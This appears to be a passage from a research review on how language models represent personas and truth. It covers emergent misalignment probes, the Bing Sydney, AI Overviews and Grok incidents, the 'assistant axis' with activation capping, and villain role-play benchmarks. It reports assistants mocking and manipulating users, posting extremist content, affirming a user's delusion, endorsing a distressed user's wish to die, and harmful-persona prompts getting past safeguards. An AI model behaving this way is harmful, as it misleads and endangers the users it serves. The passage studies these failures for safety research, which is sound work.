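| Bad medical advice (emergent misalignment) | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the model was trained on answers in character, the persona's false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, while statements that were true then and now scored 0.86. So the model spoke as Darwin without coming to treat his mistakes as facts. When challenged, it often withdrew a claim but stayed in character. It stood by true statements from the persona's era 65% of the time.

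When the model was given only a persona prompt, the scores of true and false statements all fell, but the scores of the persona's own beliefs still fell less than those of claims he would have rejected. This happened for all 15 personas. A statement's score was also somewhat related to whether the model defended it. The model defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below the average, and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it.

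Character training changed the larger model more. It also made the model 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths that the persona could not have known.

The misaligned model differed from the role-players in which statements it defended. It stood by only 35% of true statements, a lower rate than for its false claims, whereas the original model defended truths more readily. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. If so, the toxic persona is more than a role the model plays. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, whose latents show which persona becomes stronger but not how much the rest of the network changes.

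However, the rows of the table use different statements. The +0.28 comes from claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them. Probe scores for neutral statements hardly changed. The behavioural figures for the misaligned model cover all 13 categories of statement, including the neutral ones. A fairer comparison would also test the Darwin model on atrocities and the misaligned model on the ether. Differences in the amount of training do not explain the gap, because it remained when the researchers gave a character model the same number of examples as a misaligned one.

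The praise for tyrants is also closer to a value statement than to a factual one, so its score is harder to interpret. If a probe trained on plain facts scores the praise higher than before, the model might represent the praise as true, the tyrant as good, or the sentence as merely more natural.

Training can change the direction that separates true from false, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each trained model. The similarity between the old and new directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones, was about 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training. The researchers take the large change under emergent misalignment as a sign that the model's view of the world had changed. However, the size of the change is a poor measure of how deeply a model has taken on a character's beliefs, because character training changed the direction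 more but raised the scores less.

### Probes that follow a character's opinion

A probe can separate true statements from false ones without measuring what the model believes. The clearest examples come from probes that researchers train without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed such a method. For each question, they made one text x⁺ that answers yes and one text x⁻ that answers no, then searched for a probe p that minimises:

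[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first part is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if the probe gives one answer a probability of 0. The idea was that few things in a model besides truth would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula. One such property is whether someone called Alice would answer yes. If p(x⁺) is 1 and p(x⁻) is 0 when she would, and the reverse when she would answer no, both parts of the formula are zero, however often Alice is wrong.

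They then showed that this can happen in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a model from 2022, film reviews followed by a statement that Alice thought the review positive or negative, chosen at random. Probes trained without labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. The model's internal activity formed groups by Alice's opinion, and within each group it separated by whether the review was positive. So the model represented both, and the method found the more prominent one.

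Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation: the probe may have detected only whether the last word of the text matched the word Alice had used. In another experiment, which is less open to this objection, Alice classified texts by topic but always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On a new text about a company, almost half the probes trained by Burns and colleagues' method predicted her wrong answer before she gave it. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Simpler methods without labels mostly predicted the correct topic.

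Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, and Sturgeon and colleagues used labels, but labels do not entirely remove the problem. In a set of plain facts, true statements are also the ones that a well-informed speaker would make, so a probe could learn to detect what the speaker would say. Sturgeon and colleagues' results are evidence against this for role-play. If their probe had detected what the speaker would say, Darwin's beliefs should have scored close to 1 when the model spoke as Darwin. The researchers also found that the direction separating what a persona believed from what he rejected had almost no relation to the truth direction, with a similarity of −0.003. This is consistent with a model that represents a character's opinions separately from the facts, although outdated science may differ from invented errors in other ways too.

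Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes might partly track how coherent or likely a statement is. They cite Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), whose *Truth-value judgment in language models* concludes that "truth directions" are sensitive to context. So even a probe that measures belief correctly in isolated statements may give different results in a conversation.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports such a difference. The researchers replayed conversations involving role-play or jailbreaking to a Gemma model that had not taken part in them. One conversation was about whether the model was conscious. As the conversation went on, the model's internal marking of general facts stayed roughly the same, but its marking of questions related to the conversation could change dramatically. Sturgeon and colleagues scored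 isolated statements, so their probes could have missed changes that build up over a long role-play, especially in what a model represents about itself.

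## Persona changes and villain role-play in deployed assistants

In 2023, Microsoft's search chatbot began to sound like someone else, and the company partly blamed long conversations. Incidents like this show how assistants behave with real users, but they usually have several possible causes. An odd reply may come from the training text, the developer's instructions, web pages or posts retrieved while answering, or what the user has said so far.

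### Bing's Sydney

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot ran on several technologies, including GPT-4 (Microsoft, 2023). Roose (2023) wrote in the New York Times article *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that the chatbot had declared its love for him. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), it also told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that he was not happily married. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot was irritable with other testers, insisting that the year was 2022 and telling people who corrected it to change their attitude.

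Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post published about a week after the launch, linked such replies to sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suggested that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. In a second post with the same heading, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. It later allowed six turns per conversation and let users choose between a more precise and a more creative tone.

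Roose's conversation fits the second cause. TheBlaze reports that he asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", a question people mostly ask someone who might have a dark side. This raises the weight of characters with something to hide in the weighted sum over speakers. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares the conversation to improvised theatre, where performers build on whatever their partners offer.

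The evidence that conversation length is a cause is weaker. A long conversation gives a chatbot more chances to go wrong, even if the risk on each turn stays the same. People who keep going for two hours may also be the ones trying to provoke it. According to Microsoft, only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. To isolate the effect of length, Microsoft would have had to compare the risk on, say, the third and the twentieth question among users asking similar things.

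An earlier exchange suggests that the chatbot's hostility did not depend on conversation length alone. In November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Gupta wrote that it became rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia, and that when she threatened to report it, it replied "You are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft said it had begun testing a chat feature with that codename in India in late 2020. If they were genuine, the model cannot have learned this behaviour from press coverage of Sydney in 2023, which came later.

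In Gupta's conversation, Sydney came close to a value inversion, since it mocked the person it was supposed to help. Roose's conversation is a poor example of the Waluigi effect, because Sydney's persona changed to that of a lovesick chatbot, which is not the opposite of a helpful one.

### Satire in Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing machine-written summaries called AI Overviews with its search results in the United States. Fortune (2024) quotes one that recommended eating the right rocks for their minerals and another that recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce.

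The error lay in how the system handled its sources, not in a change of persona, and the summaries kept their usual earnest tone. Google explained in *AI Overviews* that the feature combines a language model with Google's search rankings and shows information that top results support, rather than simply answering from training data. Almost nobody had ever asked how many rocks to eat, so few web pages covered the subject. One was a satirical article, apparently from the Onion, that a maker of geological software had republished on its website.

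Republishing the article removed much of the context that showed it was a joke. Readers of the Onion know that it prints jokes, but a geology company's name makes advice about rocks look more serious. The suggestion about glue came from a Reddit comment about ten years old, according to 9to5Google. Google described such forum posts as "sarcastic or troll-y".

A later mistake confused use and mention more clearly. 9to5Google reports that AI Overviews began drawing on news articles about the glue incident and kept recommending glue. The journalists had repeated the advice only in order to report that it was wrong, much like the people whose rebuttals GPT-4 misread.

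Google's remedies mostly changed which sources the system used. Google limited satire, humour and forum posts, and stopped showing summaries for nonsensical questions. Restricting forum posts doesn't require the model to get better at recognising sarcasm, but it also excludes sincere advice from people with first-hand experience.

Google found violations of its content policies in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. That figure covers harmful or obscene summaries, so it doesn't measure how often the system mistook a joke for advice. Screenshots on social media aren't a reliable measure either, because Google says many were fake, including some about depression and smoking during pregnancy.

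### Grok's extremist posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update had reactivated old code, which for 16 hours made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

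The Decoder reports that the fault involved outdated lines in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. These lines led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X and instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect statements. After xAI removed them, the new prompt instructed Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that the media and X were biased.

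An assistant normally treats the posts in a thread as text to answer, but an instruction to mirror them turns them into examples of how it should talk. The posts probably helped determine which character Grok played, since the same instruction might have had little visible effect in a thread about gardening. This was a value inversion, because xAI had meant Grok to be helpful and truthful, but it required no change to the network.

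The company's claim that the model was not at fault is harder to accept in full. The old code may explain why the posts started that day, but Grok must already have learned how to write like a Nazi, and another model might have refused under the same instructions. PolitiFact attributes Grok's repeated problems to both its training material and its instructions. The July update also cannot explain Grok's behavior two months earlier, when it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked and produced Holocaust denial.

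### Separating the causes

A developer with complete records could test these explanations by replaying a conversation and removing one thing at a time, such as a line of the system prompt, a retrieved page, an earlier turn or the user's last message. If the behaviour stops, the removed text was necessary for it. More than one deletion may have this effect. With Grok, removing either the instructions to copy posts or the posts themselves would probably have stopped the behaviour. If the behaviour continues whichever part is removed, the cause is more likely to be in the network.

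Replaying an incident can't identify the training text responsible. That would require training another copy of the model without the suspected text, or tracing the behaviour back to particular documents. Sydney's statements that it wanted to escape resemble both science fiction about rebellious machines and the news and forum posts about that fiction. Grok could have taken the name "MechaHitler" from its training text or from a post it was answering. Public reports can therefore establish that an assistant changed character, and often under what conditions, but they rarely show which training text it learned the character from.

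### Locating the assistant among other characters

Researchers can examine the internal activity of open models to see what changes when an assistant stops acting like itself. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a hive. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers in which the model did not take on the role, then averaged its internal activity over the rest.

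They next looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards, to roles such as reviewers and consultants. With the two most extreme roles set at 0 and 1, the ordinary assistant was 0.03 from the reviewer and consultant end. It was nearer the middle on the next nine directions.

Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as a model's average activity as the ordinary assistant minus its average activity across all the roles it fully played. When they told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its name as Qwen. When they pushed its activity along the axis, away from the assistant end, it gave its name as Alex Carter and described itself as a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often made models write mystical or theatrical prose.

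The axis seems to come mostly from pretraining. When the researchers pushed two pretrained models towards the assistant end, the models described themselves more often in supportive, professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and less often in religious ones. Both models had learned about helpful people before any chatbot training. This agrees with Marks and colleagues' account of where the assistant comes from.

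### Conversations that move a model away

To see when models leave this character unprompted, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI systems are self-aware. Messages that pressed a model to describe its inner experience, or that revealed distress, tended to produce the replies furthest from the assistant end. Roose's question about a shadow self similarly pressed Bing's model to describe its inner experience, although nobody can check whether that model had such an axis.

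The latest message mattered more than the model's earlier position. The message's content explained 53–77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This counts against the idea that a model that has changed character is stuck in the new one. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activity returned to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. Nardo might reply that the broker was only pretending to behave, but the internal measurement is some evidence that the model really had returned to the assistant character.

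A persona can be far from the assistant without having bad values, however. Lu and colleagues opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a harmless question, then followed each with harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied, but the correlations were only 0.39 to 0.52, which leaves at least 73% of the variation unexplained. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers. The axis is therefore better for detecting a change of persona than a reversal of values.

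### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models near the assistant end with a method called activation capping. If h is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a token, v is the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed, they replaced h with:

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the model's position h · v is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 × v and raises the position to 5. The researchers applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ near the average position of the ordinary assistant.

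Without capping, prompts that assigned a harmful persona succeeded in 65–89% of cases across the three models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

Capping also helped with unintended drift. In one replayed conversation, a user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen originally answered, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it expressed doubt and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These are a handful of conversations with simulated users, and none of the three models was among the most capable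 of its time.

With capping, Qwen still played the information broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused. A novelist who wanted a convincing criminal would find that unhelpful, and none of the four ability tests measured fiction writing.

### Villains who are too nice

Many assistants play villains badly even without capping. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models act out scenes as 800 characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Every prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and described the character and the scene. Another language model then gave each departure from the character between 1 and 5 penalty points. The score was:

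5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × M + 0.15 × T

D is the total of the penalty points, M is the largest single penalty, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The average scores fell with the characters' morals:

| Level | Example or description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning people who use questionable methods | 3.14 |
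| Egoists | People who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| Villains | Joffrey Baratheon, a cruel boy king | 2.62 |

Scores dropped most between good characters and selfish ones, so models had trouble with selfishness even when a character meant no harm. GLM-4.6 played villains best, scoring 2.96, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.48. A model's rank on Arena, a public chatbot leaderboard, poorly predicted how well it played villains. Letting models reason before they answered did not help.

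The models replaced villains' cunning with open hostility more often than they made villains good, which they rarely did. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into the tower of a suspicious king. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning turned on, had the queen call the king an arrogant fool and the king threaten to send her back in pieces.

Yi and colleagues blame the models' weaker portrayals of villains on safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. This is plausible, because hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains lost the most points. But two results fit this explanation less well. Loyal characters lost more points on average than manipulative ones at every level where both appeared, and safety training does not discourage loyalty. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max also scored below all the Claude models, even though the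 researchers single out Claude for its strong safety training. A better test would compare the same model before and after safety training, with human judges checking the scores.

Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RoleCDE*, tested what models decide in character rather than how they sound. They gave 17 models dilemmas in which a role's interests conflict with ethics or the law, drawn from a set of nearly 24,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the role least often, in 13% of its choices, and GPT-4.1 most often, in 59%. Only five models exceeded 50%. The pattern was nearly the same on harder dilemmas. Fine-tuning two small models on such dilemmas made them side with their roles more often.

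Most of these roles are ordinary jobs, hobbies and family positions, so the test provides little evidence about villain role-play. In one scenario, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. GPT-4o wrote each role's values to oppose the ethical ones, so a model that reports the problem loses points, although many real compliance officers would report it too. A low score may mean that the model imagined an honest officer rather than that it dropped the role.

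These results are compatible with the behavior of Sydney and Grok. The benchmarks test how a model plays an assigned character, whereas Sydney's users and Grok's instructions changed how those assistants spoke as themselves. A model can play a requested villain stiffly and still drift from its usual persona when a user presses it about its feelings.

### Written rules for performed speech

A developer who wants convincing villains and an honest assistant has to say which of the assistant's statements count as its own. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, from performative ones, which both speakers know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Anthropic's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude may write a persuasive essay it disagrees with, play a role, or tell a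 lie that the user has asked for.

Under this rule, honesty does not require Claude to make a deceitful queen reveal her plans. Anthropic's rules about harm still apply to performed speech, because someone could use fiction to disguise a request for dangerous information. Claude could therefore portray the information broker's charm and greed in full but leave out working instructions for a crime. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

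Searle's test for fiction depends only on what the author intends, but Anthropic's definition also depends on what the other person knows. This matters in conversations like the one about a new kind of mind, where the user took Qwen's words as sincere. Under Anthropic's definition, those words would not have counted as performative even if Qwen had only been playing a mystic.

Businesses that build products on Claude can give it another name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp". They are not allowed to tell it to abandon its principles while it plays that persona, or to claim to be human when a user "directly and sincerely" asks. To follow the last rule, Claude has to recognise whether the user is speaking sincerely or in role, as well as keep track of its own role. The question "Are you human?" may come from a player who wants a warlord character's answer or from a lonely user who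 wants the truth.
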